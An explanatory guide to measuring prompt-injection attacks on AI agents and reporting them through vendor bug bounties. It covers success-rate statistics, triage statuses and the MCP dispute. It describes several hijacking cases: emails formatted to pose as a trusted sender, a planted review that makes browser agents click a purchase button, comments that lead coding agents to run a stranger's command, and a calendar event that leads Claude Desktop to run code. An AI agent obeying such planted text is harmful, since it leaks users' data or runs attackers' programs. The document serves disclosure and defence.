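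For agents that call tools, the attack success rate is 4.82%, with a very narrow confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% because there were so many attempts. That precision is misleading, since participants copied what worked and a few skilled people probably had a large influence on the totals. One person submitted a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A second competition with the same models and different participants could easily produce a rate well outside the interval.

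The absolute rates do not carry over directly to products. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages few real attackers would have. But the organisers tried each attack only once and gave attackers no chance to follow up, so a more patient attacker might do better. Dziemian and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the participants' advantages to call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message. The ranking of the models is more useful than the percentages, but it covers models from 2025, most of them with their step-by-step reasoning turned off.

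### Attacks disguised as data

Most of the competition's attacks gave the agent instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that give it false information instead. When an agent fetches an email, it receives a record with separate fields. The mail system fills in the sender's address, but the sender can write anything in the body. If an attacker writes a body that imitates the formatting of these records, the model may read one email as two, the second apparently from someone the user trusts.

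At the school, a stranger could send an email that the assistant reads as two messages, one of them apparently from the head teacher and asking for the parents' phone numbers. If the secretary has told the assistant to deal with the head's requests, it sends the list. A defence that looks for suspicious commands has little to detect, because the assistant is still carrying out the user's task.

Choi and colleagues first tested six models on their own, using date-stamped versions from OpenAI and Anthropic and preview models from Google. In 157 test cases, they asked simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment, about a record containing planted text. They counted the attack as successful when the model answered with the attacker's data. It succeeded 31% to 43% of the time with records in JSON, a common data format, and 33% to 100% of the time with simplified web pages. On the web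 pages, it succeeded a third of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and every time against OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.2 tools and put it in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies, to test whether the new type of attack could cause harmful actions as well as wrong answers. They made 108 of these attacks, and 49.1% succeeded. They also ran 935 older attacks, which planted instructions, on the same agent, and only 0.2% succeeded. A tester who used only the older attacks would have concluded that the agent was almost immune.

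Only one of seven existing defences stopped every attack. A filter designed to catch planted instructions detected none of the 108 attacks, and other defences reduced the attack success rate to between 22% and 45%. The one that succeeded was the strictest version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. With this defence, the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without it. An attack success rate for a defended agent means little unless the tester also reports how much useful work the agent can still do, because an agent that refuses to do anything would have a rate of zero.

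The study also includes working attacks on real products. Three agents that use the web (Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser) read a planted product review while summarising a page and clicked a button the attacker had chosen, such as one that buys the product. Three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) treated a stranger's comment as advice from a project's maintainer and ran the stranger's command on the user's computer. Planted text could also lead these coding agents to accept malicious code into a project without reading it, by making it appear that they had already reviewed it.

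OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, resisted the attack on web agents. It labels the buttons on a page with random codes, so an attacker cannot guess a label in advance. When the researchers added random labels to their web-page tests, the attack's success rate fell to zero for every model unless the attacker knew the code.

Choi and colleagues show that the attacks work on real products but give no success rates for them. The 49.1% success rate comes from a simulated agent built on one model, so it doesn't measure the chance of hijacking Codex or Claude Code. The product tests show that the flaw exists in products people use, and the simulation shows that the attack often succeeds against at least one recent model when it has tools.

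### From a benchmark to a product

Products surround a model with filters, confirmation prompts and settings that a benchmark may leave out. Anthropic has measured the effect of its own safeguards when Claude Opus 4.5 operates a browser. An automated attacker, which adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each environment, succeeded in 8.0% of attacks when the model had no safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The organisers of the public competition asked vendors to switch off any filters, so its success rates are for models without one of the main protections that customers have.

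Requiring the user to confirm each action should lower the rate further, but how much depends on what the user sees. Claude in Chrome requested permission to click without specifying which button or why. The coding agents displayed their reasoning with the request, including that a maintainer had recommended the command. A careful user who read this would have been more likely to approve.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention the more prompts they saw. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are presumably harmless and a careful user would approve those too. A better test would measure how often users approve harmful requests. Until a product has been tested this way, researchers who click "allow" in a demonstration should disclose that they did, and should not present their success rate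 as the rate for ordinary users.

What the agent can do and where it works also affect how often attacks succeed. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but on the graphical interface 57.1% of attacks had worked by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. A company deciding whether to approve the model for office work could not have relied on the coding result.

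The mix of attacks can distort an overall success rate as much as the choice of setting can. Zhao and colleagues ran 169 attacks on each of five models and report overall rates of 10.7% to 29.6%, or 18 to 50 successes. The 15 attacks that posted a message to the agent in a shared group chat succeeded against every model. Only three of the other 154 attacks worked on the most resistant model, so its 10.7% mostly reflects group chats in this particular set-up. Somebody who never connects the agent to a group chat faces a very different risk. CAISI recommends reporting the rate for each task separately, partly for this reason and partly because a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email does far less damage than one that runs a malicious program.

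Attackers who adapt can quickly make a benchmark outdated, so a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence about an attacker who studies the target. When CAISI tried existing attacks on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. Its testers then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks.

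Newer models have made adaptive testing more demanding, and vendors now report it. Anthropic reports an attack success rate of roughly 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 on single attempts in one of Gray Swan's tests, and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. According to The Decoder, the rate on a different Gray Swan test after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The security firm PromptArmor describes its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only one known to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding attacks that others miss, but its result is plausible, and a single well-documented success would show that the model is not immune.

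These rates don't measure how often people suffer an attack, which also depends on how many attackers try. The injection text that researchers find on public websites shows only that somebody is trying.

### When a result stops repeating

An attack that worked once often fails the next time. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, including on the models they had originally worked on. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the reruns succeeded, but many failed. Part of the reason is selection. If participants try a thousand attacks that each work 5% of the time, about 50 will succeed, and only two or three of those 50 will succeed again. A researcher who tries many versions of an attack and keeps the one that worked should therefore calculate its success rate only from new runs.

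A vendor checking a report can miss a real attack that works only some of the time. Suppose the attack works 30% of the time and the vendor's engineer tries it three times. The chance that all three attempts fail is 0.7³, or about 34%, and the engineer may then close a valid report as not reproducible. If the report includes a result such as "14 successes in 40 attempts", the engineer can work out how many attempts to make. For an attack with a 30% success rate, ten attempts would reduce the chance of missing it to about 3%.

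The vendor may also have quietly changed the model, its filters or its hidden instructions since the first test, so a result can become unrepeatable within days. Statistics can help to distinguish a change from bad luck, but only if the attack was fairly reliable to begin with. If an attack worked 24 times out of 25 last week and fails 25 times today, something has changed. If it worked only three times out of 25 last week, 25 failures today are weak evidence of a change, because three successes placed at random among the 50 attempts would all fall in the first 25 about 12% of the time.

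Researchers can partly protect themselves by running the attack in batches on different days and recording the time of each run. Some vendors also let developers choose a dated version of a model, so researchers can repeat a test months later. Choi and colleagues used dated versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and published their test cases, so others can check the results while the vendors keep those versions available. Researchers can't keep Claude in Chrome or ChatGPT Atlas at a fixed version in the same way. For a product that runs on the vendor's servers, the logs and recordings from the day of the test may be the only evidence that the attack worked.

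## Reporting a flaw to the vendor

The researcher who tested the school's assistant now has to get the record of 40 attempts, 14 of them successful, to someone who can act on it. That means finding where the vendor accepts reports, checking that it accepts this kind of flaw, writing the report and agreeing on a publication date. Researchers have done this for decades with ordinary software, but AI vendors differ much more on which flaws they accept, and many publish no rules.

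### Finding the right channel

Many companies keep a file called security.txt on their websites to tell researchers where to report flaws. A 2025 version of OpenAI's file lists the company's page on Bugcrowd (a platform that runs bug bounties for other companies), its disclosure policy and an email address.

Other vendors offer much less. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took product lists in nine AI categories from the market research firm Gartner and grouped the products by company. They then searched for each vendor's policy in security.txt files, on three bounty platforms and through search engines, and checked the results against the company's own website.

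They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address. The team may have missed a few channels, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably miss them too.

Of the companies that make their own generative models, 8% lacked a channel for reporting flaws, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine-learning platforms. The sample came from Gartner's listings, which favour established products. A small firm that builds a school assistant on another company's model is probably less likely to have a channel than these figures suggest.

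Large vendors can have too many reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and that many AI researchers did not know OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Some people post jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules) on social media instead of reporting them.

Vendors can also close reporting channels with little warning. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in October that Google had temporarily stopped taking product reports through its open-source bounty because of a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. The pause did not cover Google's separate AI bounty. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes after a similar surge, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated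 reports* (Hale, 2026). A researcher who finds no working channel can go to CERT/CC, which takes reports about any vendor's systems.

### Checking whether the flaw is in scope

Only 48 of the 264 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 into three postures:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, give detailed definitions, examples or testing guides. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, mostly add AI products or flaws to the lists in their general policy. The other eight take AI reports through a separate channel that pays nothing.
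- **Silent (115 vendors).** These accept security reports but have not updated their policies to cover AI.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** These either refuse AI reports or have no channel.

"Restrictive" is a misleading name, since only seven of the 103 vendors refuse AI reports. The other 96 are the vendors without a channel. Vendors whose policies do not mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has such a policy, but it has patched a flaw in which prompt injection let an attacker run code through its agent. Of the vendors with such policies, 49 use bounty platforms that have added AI categories to their forms. A researcher can file a report there, but has no assurance that the vendor will accept it.

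Where policies do mention particular AI flaws, whether they accept them depends heavily on the type:

| Flaw named in the policy | Mentions | In scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 9 |
| Actions beyond the user's authorisation | 8 | 8 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 |
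| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 7 | 1 |

The study gives these as percentages, including 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaking, but they are based on very few vendors. If one vendor changed its position, the first figure would move by seven percentage points and the second by nine. The 71% also covers only policies that address prompt injection. Nearly all the policies leave it out, so the ten acceptances represent at most 4% of the 264 vendors.

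The overall pattern is more reliable than any single row. Policies that name the security property an attacker breaks, such as who can read the data, put the flaw in scope in 29 of 32 mentions. Policies that name a technique are less consistent. The researcher should therefore open with "the assistant sends private files to a stranger", which shows the vendor what its customers could lose, and then mention prompt injection as the technique.

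Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives some reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty program. They typically affect only the session of the person who wrote them, so the harm to users is hard to assess. Duplicates are also hard to identify, which matters because the bounty pays only the first reporter. The first reason is a good one for jailbreaks but does not apply to indirect prompt injection, where the attacker and the victim are different people. Duplicates are still a problem there, since an attacker can reword a planted email in many ways.

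In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google also distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with useful features that need protection against large-scale misuse. The distinction is less clear for agents. The attack uses the school assistant's email feature as designed, but the secretary never asked for that email. Calling this an abuse risk would understate the problem, because the vendor could require her approval for new addresses without removing the feature.

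### What the large vendors pay for

The Edinburgh study covers policies up to August 2025, when OpenAI was among the vendors with only an unpaid channel for AI issues. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts some abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Prompt injection qualifies if an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive information, and the researcher can reproduce the behaviour at least 50% of the time. Other harmful actions by an agent can qualify if the report shows plausible and material harm.

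The 50% rule keeps OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of risk. The attack on the school's assistant worked 35% of the time, so it would not qualify. If a criminal sent the catalogue to 100 schools and that rate held, about 35 of them would lose their lists.

The announcement also does not say how many attempts a researcher should make. An attack that works half the time has about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts, which would make it look ineligible. Researchers with an attack near the threshold should therefore run it many more than ten times and report every attempt.

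Press reports disagree about the top payment in OpenAI's public safety bounty, and OpenAI's announcement gives no amount. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts it at $7,500, for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues reported with clear recommendations for mitigating them. OpenAI keeps discretion over the amounts. Some reports give $25,000, a figure that probably comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which offered that amount for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of the program's biological and chemical safety questions. The public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns for them.

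OpenAI's older security bounty pays far more, and the company raised its rewards in November 2026, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Google's AI bounty, which opened in October 2025, bases payments on the kind of harm and the importance of the product, according to SecurityWeek.

| Bounty | What the researcher shows | Top payment |
|---|---|---|
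| OpenAI safety | A severe, reproducible abuse or safety flaw, such as planted text hijacking an agent | $7,500 |
| OpenAI security | A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex | $30,000, or $100,000 if exceptional, before bonuses |
| Google AI | An attack changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones |
| Google AI | Sensitive data leaves the product | $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |

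OpenAI's staff may move a report from one bounty to the other, and because the two pay differently, researchers have a reason to argue about which one a flaw belongs in. Google has tried to avoid such disputes by having a single panel review every report and pay the highest amount that either its abuse or its security reward table allows.

Microsoft publishes a separate table for rating the severity of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mostly the parts on rewards, so researchers should save a copy of the rules in force when they report. Microsoft's definition of one class of flaw, inputs crafted to confuse a model, requires a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". This is stricter than OpenAI's 50% threshold, though the two apply to different kinds of attack.

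Anthropic invites reports on any safety concern with its models and, unlike Google, has asked researchers to look for jailbreaks. Its 2025 bounty paid up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, so one that Google's AI bounty would reject could have earned a reward from Anthropic.

These companies are not typical. Piao and colleagues found only 33 bounty programs that publish what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for any other flaw, nine paid more than they did for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one.

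### Writing the report

Reporting forms vary widely in length. Among the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven fields and MITRE's form for attacks on AI had 53. A short form makes people more likely to submit a report, but the vendor may then have to write back for basic facts.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it and the researcher's location, which can affect what laws apply. Most forms have only a field for the model's name or a free-text box. The means of access matters because people can use Claude through Anthropic's website, its developer interface or another company's product, such as Cursor, and a flaw may exist in only one of them. Researchers should include these details even when the form has no field for them.

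For the school's assistant, a useful report would begin with one sentence on the harm, followed by the exact steps, the table of test conditions and the log of one successful run. It should also explain what a stranger can do alone and what the secretary has to do. OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports to its security bounty. According to Pogorelec, it wants a reliable proof of concept because this helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could exploit it.

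Suggesting a remedy can help too. Three vendors in the Edinburgh study ask for one, and OpenAI requires one for its top safety payment, according to SecurityWeek. Remedies are harder to suggest for AI flaws than for ordinary bugs, since an outsider cannot retrain the model or see its filters. But the researcher can still suggest, for example, that the assistant ask the user before writing to a new address. Some vendors also require researchers to say whether they used AI to write the report.

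### Agreeing on a date

The researcher should propose a publication date in the first message and say whether any details are already public. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities, but only the forms from CERT/CC and Google ask for it.

Many vendors' policies include no timeline for responding to reports. In the Edinburgh study, 65% of the policies that mentioned AI committed the vendor to one, compared with 31% of the others. The commitments ranged from fixed periods, such as 90 days, to a promise to reply as soon as possible. Only about half of all the policies had a section on disclosure.

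How long a researcher should reasonably wait before publishing depends partly on where the agent runs. If it runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can change it for every user at once, so the researcher does not have to wait for customers to install a patch. If the same attack works on other companies' agents, publishing as soon as the first vendor has a fix would expose the others' users. The researcher then needs to contact those companies early and agree on one publication date with all of them.

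AI developers face the same problem when their own models find flaws in other people's software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for such cases, under which the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

### Legal exposure and safe harbour

Testing an agent can be illegal even if the researcher means well. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises accessing a computer without authorisation, and the UK has a similar law. A vendor can also sue a researcher for breaking its terms of service, or close the account that the research depends on.

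Safe harbour, the vendor's promise not to take legal action, reduces this risk and usually makes clear that the research is authorised. But the promise binds only the vendor, so a prosecutor can still bring charges, and another company can still sue because the agent reached its systems. OpenAI's safety bounty requires anyone testing the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools, to comply with the terms of any third party involved.

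Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. That is about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five. The link probably exists because companies with mature programmes tend to write fuller policies, which cover both, and not because mentioning AI causes a vendor to add the clause.

Policies can also be vague about which laws apply. Of the policies that did not mention AI, 36% told researchers to comply with legal requirements, but three quarters of those named no particular law. An instruction to obey "all applicable laws" does not help a researcher who is unsure whether a test is legal.

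A vendor may promise safe harbour for research that its bounty doesn't reward. A 2024 version of OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd, for example, excluded problems with a model's behaviour from rewards but still promised safe harbour for research on them that followed its policy. Before testing, researchers should therefore check the safe harbour terms as well as which flaws earn a bounty.

Anonymous reporting also protects researchers, but only three of the 12 systems Longpre and colleagues examined allow it. In a few cases, sending a report can itself be a crime. If a researcher gets a model to produce sexual images of children, keeping or sending the evidence may be illegal, and few reporting systems explain what to do instead.

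*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) argues that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. This is somewhat too sweeping, because Anthropic has paid for some jailbreaks and OpenAI runs private campaigns. But a researcher who finds a jailbreak outside those schemes may well have neither a reporting channel nor legal protection.

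### One report for several vendors

In 2025 Longpre and more than 30 other researchers proposed a common system for reporting flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, their first recommendation was a standard report template with rules for good-faith testing. They also called for developers to open broad disclosure programmes with safe harbour, and for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected. Longpre described the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West" in an article carried by the MIT Media Lab. HackerOne backed standard reports and safe harbour, and would also benefit from them commercially.

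The template and the shared infrastructure have since become a working tool called FLARE-AI. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Researchers filling in the form first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. Only six of the up to 30 fields are compulsory.

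FLARE-AI then produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The researcher can download it or choose recipients, and if the report names a particular model, the tool suggests the relevant developers, coordinators and databases. The tool does not store reports by default, because a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. Sending a report to more companies still raises the risk of a leak, which the researcher has to weigh against leaving some of them uninformed.

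In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the tool's public release on 1 July and said that only a few organisations were receiving reports through it. Security researchers had used prototypes to report flaws they already knew about, which helped the designers fix confusing questions. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads people to report more flaws or vendors to fix them sooner.

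Developers have made less progress on broad programmes with safe harbour. OpenAI's safety bounty moves towards this by paying for reports of agent hijacking that may not count as a security vulnerability, but it excludes jailbreaks and most problems with what a model writes. A bill announced in the US Congress in June 2026 would give the federal government a central role in tracking AI flaws.

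## How vendors triage a report, and what closing it as informative means

The vendor of the school's assistant now has a report of 40 attempts and 14 successes and must decide what to do with it, which security teams call triage. On a bounty platform, the first reader may not work for the vendor. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, HackerOne staff can validate a report before the vendor's team reviews it, and the vendor may still change the severity or the outcome. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a handbook for the company's security engineers, advises them to "trust but verify" this first check. The engineers then decide whether the report is out of scope, duplicates another or describes a feature. Only valid, in-scope reports get a CVSS score.

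### What the engineer has to decide

Triage comes down to five questions:

1. Can the vendor reproduce the attack?
2. Is the report new?
3. Does the attack cross a boundary that the product promises to hold?
4. Whom does it harm?
5. Can the vendor fix it?

An engineer triaging a report may try an intermittent attack only a few times, see it fail every time, and ask the researcher for more information. On HackerOne, a report that waits more than 30 days for the researcher's answer closes automatically as informative. The status can therefore mean that the researcher missed the message, or that the vendor studied the report carefully and decided not to act on it.

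Deciding whether a report is new can also be difficult. HackerOne lets vendors mark a report as a duplicate if it shares an underlying cause with other reports and a single fix would resolve them all. A vendor could stretch this rule to cover every email containing a prompt injection, since they all exploit the same weakness. It might then close the first report to show stolen phone numbers as a duplicate of an older one in which the agent only produced a silly sentence.

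Under Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses*, a duplicate also takes on the status of the original, so if the vendor decided not to fix the flaw in the first report, the second gets the same status. But a vendor can't mark a report as a duplicate of one it has already resolved. If the attack still works, Bugcrowd treats it as a bypass of the fix, which can earn a new reward. A reworded catalogue that gets past the assistant's new filter should count as a new report.

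The third question depends on the vendor's threat model, which states which attackers and conditions the product should withstand. The same uniform catalogue attack, with the same loss to the parents, can violate one threat model and not another. If the vendor promises that only the user can tell the assistant to send mail, the attack breaks that promise. If the vendor promises only that the assistant will stay within the permissions the user granted, the promise holds, because the secretary allowed the assistant to send mail.

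To answer the fourth question, the engineer looks for harm to somebody other than the attacker. Evidence of harm can get a report accepted even if the rules would otherwise exclude it. Piao and colleagues found that, of the nine vendors with the most detailed AI policies, five make exceptions for demonstrable harm and four make them for reproducible attacks or a strong proof of concept. The travel company Priceline, for instance, reviews AI flaws case by case and pays if somebody could exploit them "in a meaningful way".

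The last question is easy to misread as being about the model alone, when the vendor may still be able to fix the product. Nobody can patch a model's tendency to follow planted text as they would patch a line of code, but the vendor could make the assistant ask before writing to a new address.

### The closing statuses

HackerOne and Bugcrowd use similar words for a closed report, with some differences in meaning.

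| Status | On HackerOne | On Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The vendor has fixed the flaw and nobody should be able to reproduce it | The report was valid and the vendor has fixed the flaw |
| Duplicate | Somebody has already reported the issue, the vendor already knew of it, or one fix covers several reports | The report repeats an earlier one and takes on its status |
| Informative (Bugcrowd: informational) | The information is valid but requires no action | The vendor can reproduce the issue but will not fix it |
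| Not applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible issue and shows no security implications | The report does not apply to the vendor's application |
| Won't fix | Not a separate status | The former name for "informational" |

Bugcrowd originally used "won't fix" for reports that were technically true but did not matter in a particular context, were already mitigated, or described a risk the vendor had accepted. It renamed the status "informational" to be more neutral and said it would count these reports as accepted, where its platform had previously treated them as weak rejections. Its documentation is still inconsistent, because the page for customers lists "informational" under accepted reports, while the page for researchers lists it under rejected reports but also calls informational reports valid.

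Other organisations use different criteria. Intigriti, another bounty platform, uses "informative" only for useful reports that do not describe a distinct, exploitable vulnerability meeting the programme's requirements. Google closes a report as "won't fix" when its security team decides the issue does not warrant a separate security bug. Even after Google accepts a report, the panel that decides on rewards can still find that the product is working as intended.

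When a vendor closes a report as informative on HackerOne, it concedes that the report contains valid information. On Bugcrowd, it also concedes that the behaviour is reproducible. Vendors may not like to admit this much, though researchers often suggest that they have conceded more. The vendor doesn't concede on either platform that the behaviour is a vulnerability or that anyone is likely to suffer from it. The status doesn't establish that the product is safe, either. HackerOne notes that vendors often use it for accepted risk, meaning that they know about a danger and have decided to tolerate it.

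Vendors also use "informative" to close reports that are out of scope, describe issues the vendor has already disclosed, or have timed out. Without the vendor's explanation, a reader can't tell which reason applies. Bugcrowd instructs vendors to explain their reasoning when they choose "informational".

The public sees few of these explanations. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, either side can request publication of a closed report. By default, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days if neither side objects, but this default doesn't cover reports closed as informative, duplicate or not applicable. Published reports therefore probably overrepresent the flaws that vendors agreed to fix. The refusals described below are public because researchers published them or journalists asked about them. In these replies, vendors gave their reasons but no formal closing status,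 so the refusals can't be counted as informative closures.

### Reasons vendors give for excluding AI flaws

Piao and colleagues also counted the main reasons that vendors' policies give for putting AI flaws out of scope.

| Reason | Vendors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient impact | 8 | Asana excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact" |
| Expected behaviour | 7 | Skyscanner calls some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models" |
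| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta excludes results that "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
| Low risk | 4 | GitHub accepts some risk as "a security/usability trade-off" |
| Cannot be patched | 2 | OpenAI excluded problems that "cannot be fixed directly" |

These counts come from published rules, so they don't show how often vendors use each reason to close reports, and they are too small for the ranking to mean much. Surprisingly, only two vendors cited the lack of a patch, which is what most worries David C of the National Cyber Security Centre about prompt injection. Most of the reasons concern whether the behaviour matters, and a researcher can do something about that. A better demonstration can answer "insufficient impact" and "not reproducible", but it can't do much about "expected behaviour", because the vendor and the researcher may agree on every fact and still disagree about what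 the product should protect against.

### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

The largest such disagreement of 2026 was about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools. In April, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described a "critical, systemic vulnerability" at the protocol's core. OX sells security products, including one that detects the problem.

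The dispute is about how the protocol starts a tool, which is a separate program called a server, on the user's own computer. A developer gives Anthropic's software kit a command that names the program, and the kit runs the command and exchanges text with whatever starts. The kit doesn't check that the command launches a real MCP server. If the command does something else, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run.

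This is harmless if the developer wrote the command, but dangerous if a product lets a stranger supply it, for example through a settings page that anyone on the internet can open. The stranger can then run any program on the product's server and may reach its files, passwords and chat histories. OX Security makes the same distinction in its technical write-up, labelling a fixed command as intended behaviour and a command taken from user input as bad practice.

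OX estimated the scale at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download figure is a poor measure of exposure, because one developer can download a package many times and a product is safe from this attack if no outsider can influence the command. The working attacks are better evidence, since OX ran commands on six companies' live platforms and found four ways to run commands, including prompt injection. In the coding tool Windsurf, a hostile web page could make the agent edit its own MCP settings, after which the new command ran on the user's computer without further approval. OX calls this "zero-click", although in its demonstration the user first copies a prompt from the attacker's website.

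Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". It told OX that it did not consider the report a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. It later updated its security guidance to recommend caution with this way of starting tools and left developers responsible for the safety of their own code.

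OX sent more than 30 reports to other organisations, which responded very differently.

| Product | Response | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain's MCP adapters | Refused | Authors of applications must check the input |
| FastMCP | Refused | The protocol starts programs by design |
| Cursor | Refused | The user has to accept the edit to the settings file |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned soon | Google already knew of the issue |
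| LiteLLM, Bisheng, DocsGPT | Patched | Each received a CVE |
| Upsonic | Added a warning | Received a CVE |
| Windsurf, GPT Researcher, Agent Zero | No patch listed in April | Each received a CVE |

The first four replies in the table come from flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of the vendors. Google's reply about Gemini CLI is the closest to what HackerOne means by "informative", because Google acknowledged an issue without promising to act.

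OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 12 products with CVEs, 13 projects that rejected its findings, and five CVEs that other researchers had obtained for the same kind of mistake in 2025 and 2026. OX found the problem in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf, but only Windsurf received a CVE. The other four tools require at least one click before the agent edits the settings, and their makers do not count an attack as a vulnerability if the user approved the change.

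A refusal therefore also affects what defenders can see. This research produced no CVE for the protocol itself, so a company that scans its systems may learn that its copy of LiteLLM is vulnerable but not that an internal tool contains the same mistake. Attacks on that tool would not appear in the KEV catalogue either.

### What happened to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway that companies use to send requests to many models, and it stores the keys to those models. Its chief executive and chief technology officer accepted OX's report. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) explains that the fix allows only a short list of launch programs, checks old settings against that list, and restricts two preview functions to administrators. These functions let a user try out an MCP server before saving it, and they had been the easiest way to run a command without leaving a stored record.

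The post also emphasised that outsiders could not have exploited the flaw, because an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key. This common defence is reasonable to an extent, since a flaw that only a company's own staff can use is less urgent than one open to everybody. LiteLLM's bounty reflects this by paying for supply-chain flaws and for access without a key.

On 8 June, CISA added a LiteLLM flaw to the KEV catalogue. The flaw has a different CVE from the one OX obtained, but it affects the same two preview functions and the same release fixed it, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). Any key, even one with low privileges, had been enough to use them. Researchers at the security firm Horizon3.ai then showed that an attacker could do without a key by combining the flaw with another in Starlette, a web framework LiteLLM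 relies on.

No details of the real attacks are public, and nobody has confirmed that the attackers used the Starlette flaw, so the case doesn't prove that "the attacker needs access" was a bad argument when LiteLLM made it. It does show that the argument can stop being valid, because requiring a key protects a product only while every component that checks the key works.

Both sides of the MCP dispute can cite this case. Anthropic can point out that LiteLLM had let low-privilege users supply commands, and that it stopped this without any change to the protocol. OX can reply that attackers exploited the kind of mistake it had warned about.

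### The calendar event

Anthropic had refused a related report two months earlier. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, by the browser security company LayerX, describes an attack on extensions that give the Claude desktop application access to a user's calendar, files and programs. In the demonstration, a calendar event contained instructions to download and run code. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and take care of them. Claude read the event and passed its instructions to an extension that can run programs, which ran the code with the user's full privileges. LayerX reported that no confirmation prompt appeared.

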